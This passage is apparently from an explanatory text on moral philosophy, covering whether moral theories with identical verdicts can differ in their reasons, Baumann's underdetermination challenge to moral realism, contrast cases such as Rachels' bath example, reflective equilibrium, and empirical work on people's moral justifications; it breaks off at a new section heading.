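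Motives can enter the verdicts more directly if we count "charge a fair price out of respect" and "charge a fair price for profit" as separate options. Ross would have objected that we can't choose our motives at will, so no one can have a duty to act from a particular one. But a Kantian may distinguish acts by their maxims. The honest but selfish shopkeeper may then be choosing a different option from the respectful one, and a theory that ranks only results may miss a difference in verdict. According to *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics can't be turned into a substantive form of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts. If so, fewer theories have a consequentialist equivalent than consequentializers claim.

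### What is left of an outweighed reason

Ross thought that a duty still exists when another duty outweighs it. The woman who stayed with the child was right to break her promise, but she still had a reason to keep it, and many people would say she owes something to the person she left waiting.

We can construct an equivalent theory on which she had no such reason. We take structure A (H 3, P 1, T 1) and add that a promise has no weight when the option that keeps it prevents no injury and some alternative does. In A, any option that prevents an injury beats any option that doesn't, by at least 3 to 2. The new clause therefore removes weight only from options that would lose anyway, so the same options remain permissible in every context. But on the amended theory, the woman's promise wasn't outweighed, because it had an unspoken exception for emergencies like this one.

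Kamm interprets constraints in a similar way. Suppose that we may kill one person only if this saves at least 50. We could say that the right not to be killed has a large but finite weight, which 50 lives can outweigh. According to Schroeder, Kamm suggests instead that the right is absolute but limited in content, a right not to be killed *to save fewer than 50*. Both interpretations permit the same killings. When a killing is permitted, the first implies that the victim's right was outweighed, while the second implies that the killing overrode no right of hers.

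Whether the woman must ring and apologise afterwards is a question about a further choice, and the answer is another verdict, so it can't separate theories that agree on every verdict. If the original theory requires her to apologise because she left a reason unmet, and the amended one doesn't because she left none, the theories disagree about a case and are not equivalent. A defender of the amended theory can restore the agreement by adding a duty to apologise to anyone we have disappointed, whatever the reason. Both theories then require her to ring, so their verdicts match again.

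Regret is a better candidate because it is a feeling rather than an option. Schroeder suggests that goodness might have a role in assessing attitudes such as desire, hope and regret, which would give it a function besides guiding choice. But regret is an uncertain guide to reasons. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel terrible, and in a different way from a bystander, but he didn't act against any reason he had weighed and set aside. If the woman regrets missing her appointment, her regret may likewise show only that something bad happened and that she was the one involved.

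Schroeder's own example concerns acts that are wrong even though they have better outcomes than some permissible alternative. A doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, or a lawyer tricks a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. A theory with constraints ranks these acts high for goodness but still forbids them. The consequentialized version has only one ranking, which places them at best just below the worst permissible act. It places giving slightly too little to charity there too, though that seems a very different kind of wrong. Schroeder thinks the difference may matter for punishment, forgiveness and restitution, but he leaves the argument for another paper. Punishing someone and demanding repayment are acts, so if the theories disagreed about when to do either, they would disagree in their verdicts. Forgiveness is harder to classify because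 it is at least partly a change of heart.

### What to tell someone who asks why

Dietrich and List object that a ranking of options does not explain well why $x$ is permissible and $y$ is not. If we say "because $x$ is better", someone can fairly ask what about $x$ and $y$ makes $x$ better. With a reasons structure, we can answer by naming the relevant properties.

The explanation we should give in conversation also depends on who is asking. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* gives the example of telling someone that Jim was wrong to say he'd pay them back, because he was lying. If the speaker and listener share enough of their morality, the speaker doesn't need to add why lying is wrong. But if wrong acts are wrong because they treat people as mere means, that is what makes them wrong even if nobody has ever thought of it.

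The friend left waiting will probably be satisfied to hear that a child was about to fall, and both of the people at the start of this section could recommend that answer. Giving an answer is an act, so their theories must also agree on which answers are permissible. They would disagree only if morality required the woman's answer to be *true* and not merely sincere. "Because God allows nothing else" would then be permissible on one theory and forbidden on the other, and the two would no longer be equivalent. If the duty is only to say what we believe, then on both theories believers and unbelievers alike should give their own honest answer. The theories would still disagree about which of those answers is true, and if any disagreement is about reasons, this one is. Dreier would have to say that both answers are true or that there is no fact to get right.

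### When only the verdicts matter

Several philosophers recommend consequentializing simply because it is useful, which they can do without taking a side on Dreier's thesis. Martin Peterson argues that it gives rival theorists a common language. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele model deontology and virtue theory using decision theory, but admit that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications a deontologist would give.

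Schroeder warns that the choice of format can still affect what people do. Economists often compare health programmes by how much health they produce for the money. This method can take account of how fairly the benefits are distributed, but its simplest version only adds them up. In a 1996 article on the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of lost health, Christopher Murray cited much evidence that most people care about distribution, but he left it out of the measure because the evidence conflicted and the grounds for including it were contentious. Schroeder thinks the default of adding up benefits has probably led officials to give too little weight to distribution in their decisions, even though the same framework could have represented the theory they actually held.

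## Does underdetermination give grounds for moral scepticism?

If Dreier is wrong, theories that agree on every verdict can still disagree about what makes acts right. At most one of them correctly explains why the woman should stay with the child, and we couldn't find out which by looking at verdicts on other cases. A sceptic may conclude that we shouldn't believe any of them.

Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, turns this thought into an argument against moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true or false and that some of them are true. Baumann mainly targets the many realists who also think we can know some of these truths. The argument is less of a threat to someone who claims only that there are moral truths, whether or not anyone can know them.

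### The argument and its model in science

Scientific realists think we should believe our best theories' claims about both observable things and unobservable ones, such as electrons. Philosophers of science often count underdetermination as one of the two main challenges to this view. Baumann adapts the argument to morality by replacing observations with moral verdicts.

| Step | Science | Ethics |
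|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Even our best scientific theories have rivals that fit all the same observations. | Even our best moral theories have rivals that give all the same verdicts. |
| Premise 2 | Some of these rivals are as believable as the originals. | Some of these rivals are as believable as the originals. |
| Premise 3 | When two rivals are equally believable, we should withhold belief. | When two rivals are equally believable, we should withhold belief. |
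| Conclusion | We should withhold belief in even our best scientific theories. | We should withhold belief in even our best moral theories. |

Two theories are rivals here if they can't both be true. Premise 1 is easy to establish because it allows absurd rivals, like the story of the planted fossils. Premise 2 excludes those. For the conclusion to follow, it must mean that each of our best theories has at least one equally believable rival.

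The conclusion applies to theories' explanations of what makes acts right, not to the verdicts about which acts are right. We can still be certain that the woman should stay with the child, but we can't claim to know whether this is ultimately because leaving would fail to treat the child as an end or because the best principles require her to stay. Baumann warns the sceptic against extending the doubt to the verdicts. We think the theories are tied only because they account equally well for the verdicts, so doubting the verdicts on the basis of the tie would undermine the argument's starting point.

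The tie also has to hold for all possible verdicts. Scientific realists point out that new data broke many famous ties in science. Baumann thinks moral realists may not be able to give this reply, because a moral theory usually covers future and imaginary cases too.

### How it differs from the argument from disagreement

The older argument from moral disagreement starts from the fact that people's verdicts about what is right conflict widely and deeply. J. L. Mackie, who gave the argument its classic modern form, thought we could explain this conflict better without supposing that there are moral truths to find. The cultural or evolutionary origins of moral beliefs might explain it instead.

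Realists have good explanations for much of this disagreement. Some people are prejudiced, and others are wrong about the non-moral facts, like someone who sees nothing wrong with killing animals for fun because he thinks they can't feel pain. Some questions may be vague, such as when a fetus becomes a person. But these explanations are less convincing when the people who disagree are philosophers who have spent their lives on the subject and know the same facts.

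Baumann's argument begins with theories that agree about every case, so it doesn't need conflicting verdicts. This rules out one more reply. Folke Tersman has suggested that realists can explain why some people reach false verdicts by saying that those people hold false fundamental principles. *Skeptical Repercussions* points out that this explanation doesn't help here, because nobody has reached a different verdict and the fundamental principles are what is in dispute.

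The older argument, from disagreement, applies to a pair of moral theories only if they conflict over cases. The newer argument, from underdetermination, applies only if they agree, so the two can't both apply to the same pair. But a realist who answers the older argument by showing that our best theories agree establishes the first premise of the newer one.

### Are there any real rivals?

If Dreier is right that equivalent theories are one theory in two notations, they are not rivals and premise 1 is false. This reply succeeds for some pairs, such as the guest's two ways of describing a polite slice, but is less convincing for Kantianism and rule consequentialism. In his 2018 paper on Parfit, Baumann says there is no obvious way to translate the explanations of one tradition into those of another, and that a theory that accepted the consequentialist explanation of rightness would no longer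 be Kantian. He allows that there might be a surprising translation, but thinks it's up to the critic to find it.

Another reply is that there are too few examples of underdetermination to matter. This is a serious complaint in science, where most of the standard cases come from physics and leave biology or chemistry untouched. In ethics, one equally believable rival to the best theory is enough, because a moral theory covers nearly all of morality. *Skeptical Repercussions* argues that the sceptic may therefore be quite close to establishing the first two premises, if Parfit has identified the best theories and they agree. Baumann admits that this is "still a big if" and doesn't claim to know which moral theory is best.

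Critics may also object that the rival theories are artificial, because philosophers have stretched them until they agree and they now have little to do with Kant or with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. In the last chapter of his book, *Looking Back and Ahead*, Baumann replies that philosophers made these changes for good independent reasons, not to prove that moral theories are underdetermined. Bentham counted only pleasure as good, Mill distinguished higher from lower pleasures, and G. E. Moore added other goods. Each change brought consequentialism closer to common sense, and agent-relative value may be the latest such change. Deontologists revised their theories too. Ross, for example, introduced prima facie duties because he couldn't accept that we must keep a promise however terrible the consequences.

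Baumann adds that many moral philosophers now use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They revise their principles and their judgments about cases in light of each other until the two cohere. If theorists in every tradition give weight to the same common-sense judgments, their theories will tend to converge.

Baumann uses this history to answer a further suspicion, that it would be too much of a coincidence for theories with really different explanations to agree on every verdict. But the history only explains part of the agreement. Philosophers revise their theories in response to counterexamples that someone has thought of, so it is unsurprising that the theories agree about lying, promising and killing one to save five. This doesn't explain why they should also agree about all the cases nobody has considered. To explain that, we need either an argument like Parfit's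 or a theory built to copy another's verdicts, and such a theory is again open to the charge of artificiality.

### Are the rivals equally believable?

A theory needs more than the right verdicts to be believable. Scientists also consider, for example, whether it is simple and whether it relies on assumptions made up to rescue it. Laudan and others argue that standards like these can favour one of two theories that fit the same data. If such standards also apply in ethics, premise 2 may be false.

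Some sceptics about science reply that simplicity may be a good reason to use a theory but is no reason to think it true, as Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Others, such as Dana Tulodziecki, accept that standards like simplicity matter but doubt that they will settle the choice between theories, since one theory may do better by one standard and its rival by another.

Baumann advises moral sceptics to follow Tulodziecki rather than van Fraassen. Van Fraassen's answer is tempting in science because the alternative is to show, for one theory after another, that the standards don't break the tie. A moral sceptic has to show this only for the best moral theory. Also, if only the verdicts bear on whether a moral theory is true, it becomes hard to say what equivalent theories disagree about, which leads back to Dreier's view.

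Baumann argues that the standards won't settle the choice between theories, on the evidence that they haven't so far. He can't see how we would begin to weigh Portmore's attractive idea about best outcomes against the complaint that consequentialized theories give the wrong reasons, and he suspects the two may be incommensurable.

If we can't compare the two theories, premise 2 isn't quite true as it stands, because they are not *equally* believable. Similarly, a career in law and a career as a clarinettist may be impossible to rank without being equally good. The sceptic can easily repair the premise by saying instead that neither theory is more believable than the other, and that this is reason enough to withhold belief.

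A more serious problem is that hardly anyone involved thinks the rival theories are equally plausible. Baumann notes that consequentializers regard their own theories as at least as plausible as the originals, and takes this as a good sign for premise 2. But Portmore recommends consequentializing a theory because he thinks doing so improves it, and Kamm thinks that a consequentialist copy of her theory would miss the point. Neither side has convinced the other, but that doesn't show that the theories are equally plausible.

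Someone might claim to just see which explanation is right. *Skeptical Repercussions* argues that this goes too far, because the person would have to admit that their favoured explanation makes no difference to any verdict, that it isn't simpler or better by any other general standard, and that people who have thought about it just as carefully disagree. This is a good answer to someone who claims to see that Kantianism is right and rule consequentialism wrong. It is much weaker when nobody believes the rival explanation, as with the theory that being the small slice on this plate outweighs being the medium slice. We don't seem to need further argument to reject that theory. Baumann observes that ethicists often dismiss a theory because they find its reasons implausible in themselves. He says that this doesn't affect his argument, but it does affect which rivals the sceptic can use.

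Premises 1 and 2 also have to be true of the same pair of theories. This is currently the argument's weakest point, because no pair philosophers have proposed clearly satisfies both. The constraint against killing and its agent-relative copy give the same verdicts, but critics deny that the copy is as believable as the original. Many people find each of Parfit's three theories believable, but his critics deny that the three give the same verdicts.

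### Do we have to withhold belief?

Even if we did find such a pair of theories, a realist could still say that one of them is true and that we'll never know which. The number of stars in the universe is either odd or even, whether or not anyone can count them.

Baumann finds this much less plausible in ethics. He compares moral explanation to the meanings of words. It would be strange if a word in our language had a correct meaning that none of its speakers could ever discover, and he thinks it would be just as strange if we could never discover what makes our acts right. He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Crispin Wright. We can't count the stars because of our location and instruments, and someone better placed might succeed. In the case of the woman and the child, no such limits stop us from seeing why she should stay, so the realist needs another explanation of why we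 can't find out.

This is a fair demand, but it may not support scepticism. If it makes no sense to suppose that there are undetectable facts about what makes acts right, then we should say that there is no fact about which of two perfectly tied theories is correct, and so nothing for us to be ignorant of. Baumann presents his challenge as one about knowledge, not meaning, but this defence of it pushes us back towards Dreier's view that equivalent theories leave nothing to disagree about.

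The realist who gives this reply accepts premise 3, since believing that one of two theories is true is consistent with withholding belief from each. So the reply doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that we can't use the argument's conclusion to show that there are no moral truths.

To reject premise 3 outright, a realist has to say that we may go on believing one of the theories. Some philosophers of science think it is reasonable to keep the theory we already hold when a rival turns out to fit equally well. *Skeptical Repercussions* treats the same question as one about disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Conciliationists think we should withhold belief when we find that our peers disagree with us, while steadfasters think we may keep our belief. Baumann argues only that conciliation is at least as reasonable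 about moral explanations as about scientific ones, without trying to settle the general dispute.

Baumann also answers an objection specific to ethics, that autonomy may require each of us to make up our own mind about what to do, so we shouldn't give up a moral belief just because others reject it. He replies that when theories agree on every verdict, nobody has to defer to anyone about what to do. Only our beliefs about why acts are right are in question, and he thinks suspending those doesn't threaten our autonomy.

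The theories' agreement about what to do also makes this scepticism easy to live with. Someone who can't decide between two theories that disagree about a case may not know how to act, but if the theories are equivalent, she can act on either without choosing between them.

### Can a realist accept not knowing why?

Realists could also accept the whole argument and say that it doesn't affect their view that there are moral truths and that we know some of them. "The woman should stay with the child" is one such truth, and the argument gives no reason to doubt it.

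Baumann sets out this view in *A New Position in Metaethics* and calls it "constructive deonticism". He models it on van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims at theories that fit the observations, and that to accept a theory we need only believe that it fits them. On the moral version, to accept a theory we need only believe that its verdicts are correct. Its explanations may be true or false, but we suspend judgment about them.

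We could then choose between moral theories by their usefulness. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen suggests using consequentialism for climate change, because it handles large-scale policies and uncertain outcomes well, and contractualism for small-scale cases of promise-breaking. He doesn't think this makes either theory more likely to be true. Baumann adds the example of a human rights lawyer who wants the law to protect some further human need. The lawyer may argue that it should be a human right because this is the most effective way to protect it, while remaining agnostic about whether human rights really exist.

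Whether this counts as realism is less clear. In the philosophy of science, realists and antirealists agree about what we can observe, and van Fraassen counts as an antirealist because he suspends belief about the rest. In ethics, antirealists traditionally deny that there are any truths about right and wrong, so someone who defends the verdicts is a realist by the usual definition. Baumann thinks realists who respond this way have to explain why a position that is antirealist in science should count as realist in ethics, and why disagreement about verdicts should threaten their view if disagreement about explanations does not.

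Both have plausible explanations. Hardly anyone in the dispute over scientific realism doubts that thermometers give readings, so believing in the readings doesn't put a person on either side. But plenty of philosophers doubt that anything is really right or wrong, so anyone who calls an act right or wrong is taking a side. As for disagreement, if careful people reach opposite verdicts about the same case, we have some reason to think that people are bad at judging cases. If they all reach the same verdict but explain it differently, we have no such reason, and we may have learned only that people are bad at explaining their verdicts.

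This reply therefore still holds, but Baumann doubts that most realists would be satisfied with knowing what is right and having no idea why. In everyday life we talk as if we knew both. A realist might respond that acts are wrong either because they fail to maximize utility, because they violate Kant's principle, or because people could reasonably reject the principles that allow them. Baumann compares this to telling a sixteenth-century astronomer that either the earth or the sun is at the centre. That is true, but nobody would accept it as an astronomical theory.

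Baumann writes that he remains torn about whether to accept constructive deonticism. *Skepticism and a New Metaethical Position*, which introduces this part of his book, describes the part as much more speculative than the chapters before it.

### Does convergence support realism?

Parfit hoped his convergence argument would help realism. He thought that if we and others would still have deeply conflicting beliefs in ideal conditions, we couldn't reasonably think that only we could recognise the truth. But he thought Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

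In the 2018 paper, Baumann argues that Parfit's attempt to reconcile the theories may backfire, because the more conflicts over cases he removes, the harder it becomes to choose between them. Their defenders still disagree about what makes acts right, but once they agree on every verdict, they have lost the most obvious way of finding out who is correct.

Baumann also argues that Parfit can't use the replies open to other realists. If Parfit appealed to simplicity or some other standard to choose one theory, he would have to give up reconciling the three traditions. If he said that one theory is true but we can't know which, he would contradict his view that we shouldn't believe in moral truths that nobody could recognise even in ideal conditions. Parfit does say in one passage that disagreements about why acts are wrong don't directly challenge our ability to recognise some moral truths,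 which is close to constructive deonticism. Baumann finds this ad hoc, partly because Parfit is troubled elsewhere by disagreements about the nature of morality that aren't about particular acts either. Baumann says that the paper is not a general argument against moral realism.

Even so, convergence would help realists answer the argument from disagreement. Any version of that argument that starts from conflicting verdicts among our best theories fails if the theories turn out not to conflict, whether or not their agreement gives us any new reason to believe the verdicts.

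Baumann denies that underdetermination gives grounds for moral scepticism. At most one of several rival moral theories is true, and Baumann argues that a false theory gives no support to a verdict. So agreement among three rival theories doesn't triple the support for a verdict.

That is right about triple support, but agreement between the theories can still raise our confidence. Suppose someone gives Kantianism a 40 per cent chance of being true, rule consequentialism 30 per cent, contractualism 20 per cent, and all other theories together 10 per cent. She thinks Kantianism forbids a certain lie and the other two permit it. She should then be between 40 and 50 per cent confident that the lie is wrong, depending on the remaining theories. If she discovers that all three forbid it, she should be at least 90 per cent confident. None of the theories has become more likely, and she still knows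 that at least two of them are false, but she no longer needs to know which one is true to know that the lie is probably wrong. Baumann doubts that it makes sense to divide our belief between the traditions in percentages, but the argument doesn't require them. If she is confident that one of the three is true, and all three forbid the lie, she can be confident that it is wrong.

How much this helps depends on how the theories came to agree. A consequentialist copy of a deontological theory forbids the lie because someone designed it to match the original, so its agreement adds no evidence. Parfit's theories are a better case, but he spent much of his first volume adjusting them to fit particular examples. If he revised all three until they forbade this lie, their agreement about it mostly reflects his earlier conviction that it was wrong. Agreement about cases that played no part in the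 revisions would be much better evidence.

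## Can further judgments show which reasons are the right ones?

To find out which of several rival accounts is right, we can also collect people's judgments about new cases, chosen so that the rival reasons support different verdicts, and their judgments about the reasons themselves. Most people who think the woman should stay with the child also have an opinion about why.

### Contrast cases

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. The best-known pair is about whether killing is worse than letting die. James Rachels published it in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the debate it started. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels thinks Smith's behaviour is no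 worse than Jones's, and concludes that killing in itself is no worse than letting die. If most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, something else must make them worse.

The verdicts alone don't support this conclusion. Both men did something forbidden, and that would still be true if killing were somewhat worse. If killing the boy had a weight of −12, letting him die −10 and saving him 0, neither man would be permitted to do what he did. Rachels needs the further judgment that Smith's act is no worse than Jones's. Frances Kamm suggests a way to test this with verdicts. Suppose we could bring the boy back to life by killing the man responsible. Kamm thinks we could permissibly kill Smith to do this, but not Jones.

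Warren Quinn thinks the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep other people out, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. If Quinn is right, what Smith and Jones do can be equally bad even though killing is much harder to justify than letting die. We would learn more from cases where something might justify the death, such as the number of other people it would save.

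Scott Hill denies that the bath cases are alike. Jones could either kill his cousin or merely let him die, while Smith didn't have the second option. Sen's cake example showed how much such a difference in options can matter. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill compares two cases in which Jones has both options. In one, Jones is about to release a deadly gas when he notices that an unrelated leak will kill his cousin anyway, and he lets that happen. In the other, he patches the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill thinks the second act is at least a bit worse.

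Two pairs of cases meant to isolate the same factor now give opposite results. Kopeikin, who sides with Rachels, uses a pair in which only a coin toss determines whether a man kills someone or lets him die. Hill replies that any two acts seem more alike once we notice that only luck separates them, so these cases would seem equal whether or not killing is worse. Kopeikin and Rachels suspect that we think worse of killing because the news is full of horrible killings and rarely mentions people who let others die. Hill answers that the news may focus on killings because we already think they are worse. The dispute is now mostly about which intuitions to trust, and another pair of cases is unlikely to settle it.

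The results may also depend on whether people judge the cases together or separately. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two choices together, the total harm influenced their approval but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. Philosophers usually present contrast cases side by side, which may hide a distinction that people rely on when they judge one case at a time.

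### Why addition?

Shelly Kagan (1988) argues in *The additive fallacy* that even if everyone agreed with Rachels about the bath, we couldn't draw his conclusion. Rachels assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this depends on a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If killing always contributed the same amount, one pair of equally bad acts that differed only in that factor would show that the amount was zero. But the factors might multiply, or combine in some other way. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, says only that an act's status is a function of the relevant factors, and that function need not be addition.

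Here is an example with multiplication. Suppose that there is an objection of strength 10 to bringing about someone's death, and that the cost of avoiding the death weakens the objection to letting it happen but not the objection to causing it. Let $c$ be the cost to the agent of avoiding the death, and let $a$ be 1 if the agent merely allows it and 0 if the agent causes it. The strength of the objection is then

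$$10 - a \times c.$$

| Case | Cost $c$ | Objection to killing | Objection to letting die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy in the bath | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The agent would otherwise lose both legs | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Jones could have lifted the boy's head out of the water without any real sacrifice, so there is no sacrifice for the distinction to multiply. But many people think that you may let a stranger die if saving him would mean losing both legs, and that you may not kill a stranger to keep them. The formula fits both judgments. If we reasoned from the second pair as Rachels reasons from the first, we would conclude that killing is worse in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan uses opposed pairs in the same way. If the inference were valid, the two pairs would together prove that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

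Contrast cases are still useful when the verdicts differ. If two cases really differ in only one factor, and the act is permissible in one and wrong in the other, that factor matters there, at least in combination with the other factors present. We can conclude this without knowing how the factors combine. When the verdicts are the same, we learn much less, because the factor may matter elsewhere or may be too weak to change the verdict. We can learn more by repeating the contrast in different settings, as the two rows of the table do with the cost. A well-chosen pair can also rule out many of the rankings that earlier verdicts left open.

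### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's holism raises the same problem for reasons in general. On his view, an act's illegality can count in favour of it when the act is a protest. Dietrich and List point out that Dancy is describing two kinds of variation, neither of which implies the other. A feature may become irrelevant, or it may stay relevant but combine differently with the other features. We often can't tell which has happened. If a promise made under threat makes no difference to a verdict, perhaps the promise doesn't matter there, or perhaps the threat is a reason that cancels it out.

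A holist can still learn from contrast cases. But to apply the result to a new case, the holist has to judge that nothing else in that case changes how the factor works, and the contrast cases can't show whether that is true.

One way to resist holism is to describe the reasons differently. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Happiness seems to count in favour in the first case and against in the second. Schwarz answers that the relevant factor is people having what they deserve, which always counts in favour. His description fits the numbers in Brown's example exactly if virtue is worth 4 and having what one deserves is worth 2.

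| The person is | Brown's value | Virtue plus desert |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 + 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 + 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 + 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 + 0 |

We can say either that happiness matters and virtue determines whether it counts for or against, or that virtue and desert matter and their values add. Both accounts fit the values of all four combinations, and there is no fifth to test. Brown proves that, for any finite set of alternatives like these, we can find parts whose values add up to the values of the wholes. The parts may be as odd as "she is not both vicious and happy", and Brown doesn't claim that they explain anything. Schwarz thinks that if our list of what matters makes our values non-additive, we should revise the list. On his view, additivity is a rule for thinking systematically about value, so no case could refute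 it.

Contrast cases work by changing one factor while keeping the others fixed. We can't do that with Sen's "polite" and "biggest on offer", so contrast cases help only with underdetermination by a finite sample.

### Judging the reasons directly

It may nevertheless seem clear that the happy villain's happiness is bad *because* he doesn't deserve it. In Dietrich and List's notation, judging that a property $P$ is a reason in context $K$ means judging that $P$ belongs to $N(K)$, the set of relevant properties. Judging that $P$ outweighs another property $Q$ means judging that the weighing relation ranks $\{P\}$ above $\{Q\}$. These judgments are directly about the reasons structure, so we can use them to distinguish structures that give the same verdicts.

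We might judge, for example, that the woman who stayed with the child also had some reason to keep her appointment. Structure C, on which only injuries matter, implies that she had none. We could also have rejected C with a verdict about the choir practice. But the same judgment also counts against the amended version of A, on which promises lose their weight in emergencies. No verdict could do that, because the amended version gives the same verdict as A in every case.

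People are most confident about reasons that supporters of rival theories all accept. A Kantian, a rule consequentialist and someone who thinks that God's permission makes acts right can all say that the woman should stay because a child is about to fall. To choose between their theories, we need a judgment about why a child's fall matters, and many people have no firm opinion about that unless they have already adopted a theory. Those who have adopted one will dispute each other's evidence. The Kantian may find it obvious that cheating a customer is wrong because it uses him, but the consequentialist denies this. Such a judgment may persuade someone who hasn't taken a side, but the Kantian and the consequentialist don't share it as they share the verdict that cheating is wrong.

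### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium lets us use judgments about reasons without assuming they are all correct. When a principle conflicts with one of our judgments, whether about a case or about a reason, we give up whichever we find less credible.

Suppose one of the woman's friends is drawn to C but is also convinced that she had a reason to keep her appointment. He finds this conviction more credible than C, so he moves to A. He then considers a promise extracted by threats and judges that it gives no reason. A implies that it does, so he adds an exception for threats. He has revised his theory twice because of judgments about reasons.

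According to Baumberger and Brun, reflective equilibrium is popular in every branch of philosophy. They quote David Lewis, who thought that philosophers' common task is to find out which "equilibria" can withstand examination. His plural matters because more than one equilibrium may do so. A second friend may be less sure that the woman had a reason to go. He decides that she merely regrets missing the appointment, and accepts the theory on which promises lose their weight in emergencies. Both friends have followed the method and reached a coherent view, and they agree about every case, but the method doesn't determine whose starting convictions were better.

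Ronzoni and Valentini think we can neither rely on moral intuitions nor do without them. They propose a controlled use of intuitions, combining reflective equilibrium with a requirement that people be able to justify their principles to one another. This might eliminate a conviction that only one person finds credible, but it is less likely to help us choose between two traditions that have each persuaded many thoughtful people.

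### Do people know what their verdicts depend on?

How far we should trust judgments about reasons depends partly on whether people can identify the reasons behind their own verdicts. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with contrast cases. Volunteers on a website read 30 moral scenarios, plus two as checks on their attention, and rated what the protagonist did from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, six for each of three principles:

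- **Action:** harm that someone causes by acting is worse than equal harm that they cause by omission.
- **Intention:** harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that they foresee as a side effect.
- **Contact:** harm that someone causes through physical contact is worse than equal harm without it.

In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows it and saves five people. Three other scenarios each change one factor. Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, which tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man, which tests contact. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it there, which tests intention.

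The average ratings of 332 people differed in the direction the principles predict in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Participants then saw up to five pairs side by side and explained why they had rated the two scenarios in each pair differently. The researchers asked only about pairs on which the person's own ratings had followed the principle. They classified 526 explanations, counting one as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference that could account for the ratings.

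| Percentage of explanations that | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were sufficient | 81 | 32 | 60 |
| Offered a principle that didn't fit the person's ratings | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to explain them | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Denied any moral difference between the scenarios | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Cited a mistake, or facts not in the scenario | 10 | 29 | 32 |

The columns add up to more than 100 because an explanation could belong to several categories.

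In most explanations, participants identified the difference between acting and not acting. Fewer than a third of their explanations were sufficient for the intention pairs, although their ratings followed the intention principle too. Someone who asked these participants only for their reasons would often have missed that principle.

The contact pairs are more interesting for reflective equilibrium because people could often see that contact had made the difference but were unwilling to defend it. One participant guessed that pulling a line had misleadingly seemed more passive than pushing a man, but found that view "hard to justify now". This participant's judgment about reasons conflicts with their verdicts, and the verdicts may well be what should change. So we can't simply treat verdicts as the data and stated reasons as guesses about them.

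The percentages support only limited conclusions. One of the researchers and a colleague who knew the project classified the explanations. They agreed well on which ones were sufficient but, after correcting for chance, much less on which ones offered a principle that didn't fit. The participants were volunteers fluent in English, and a quarter had studied moral philosophy. Someone who named the right factor may have worked it out only when asked, so Cushman and colleagues think their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. An explanation such as "Evan acted and Jeff didn't" would also have counted as sufficient, even though it doesn't say why that difference should matter.

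The ratings also bear on Kagan's objection. Acting instead of omitting to act lowered the average rating by 1.69 points in one pair and by only 0.26 in another. For contact, the difference ranged from 0.10 to 1.07. We would expect this variation if a factor's importance depended on its setting, but it is weak evidence against addition because a seven-point scale is too crude to measure the weights of reasons. No factor lowered ratings in one pair and raised them in another, though all the scenarios were about life and death and none resembled Dancy's protest.

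Later work supports the findings about intention, but it involved some of the same researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used a large web sample and again found verdicts that fit the intention principle, with little variation by age, gender, education or religion. Cushman and Greene (2011) reviewed the research and concluded that people sometimes judge in line with philosophical principles they are not explicitly aware of.

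Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent events in non-moral terms, and that this helps to explain the distinctions' effect on moral judgment. For instance, if people see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff, they may be following a principle about causing harm, with no separate principle about acting. The original pairs fit both explanations, but a case in which someone causes harm by doing nothing might distinguish between them.

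Cushman and colleagues could show that an explanation was wrong only when it didn't fit the person's ratings. Suppose one person says they chose a slice of cake because taking it was polite, and another says they chose it because it wasn't the biggest. Both explanations would count as sufficient, however many plates we showed them. So we can use verdicts to check the reasons people give when the rival reasons disagree about some case, but more verdicts could also have decided between those reasons. When two theories agree about every case, a judgment about reasons can still favour one of them, but no verdict could show that the judgment is mistaken.

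## Can simplicity or another theoretical standard decide?

If neither verdicts nor judgments about reasons separate two moral theories, we can still ask whether each theory relies on sensible properties, is only a gimmick, has support besides its verdicts, and is simple. These standards could help against the moral sceptic only if meeting them makes a theory more likely to be true and not just easier to use. They also have to help us choose between carefully developed rivals, since silly theories are easy to reject anyway.

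### Natural and salient properties

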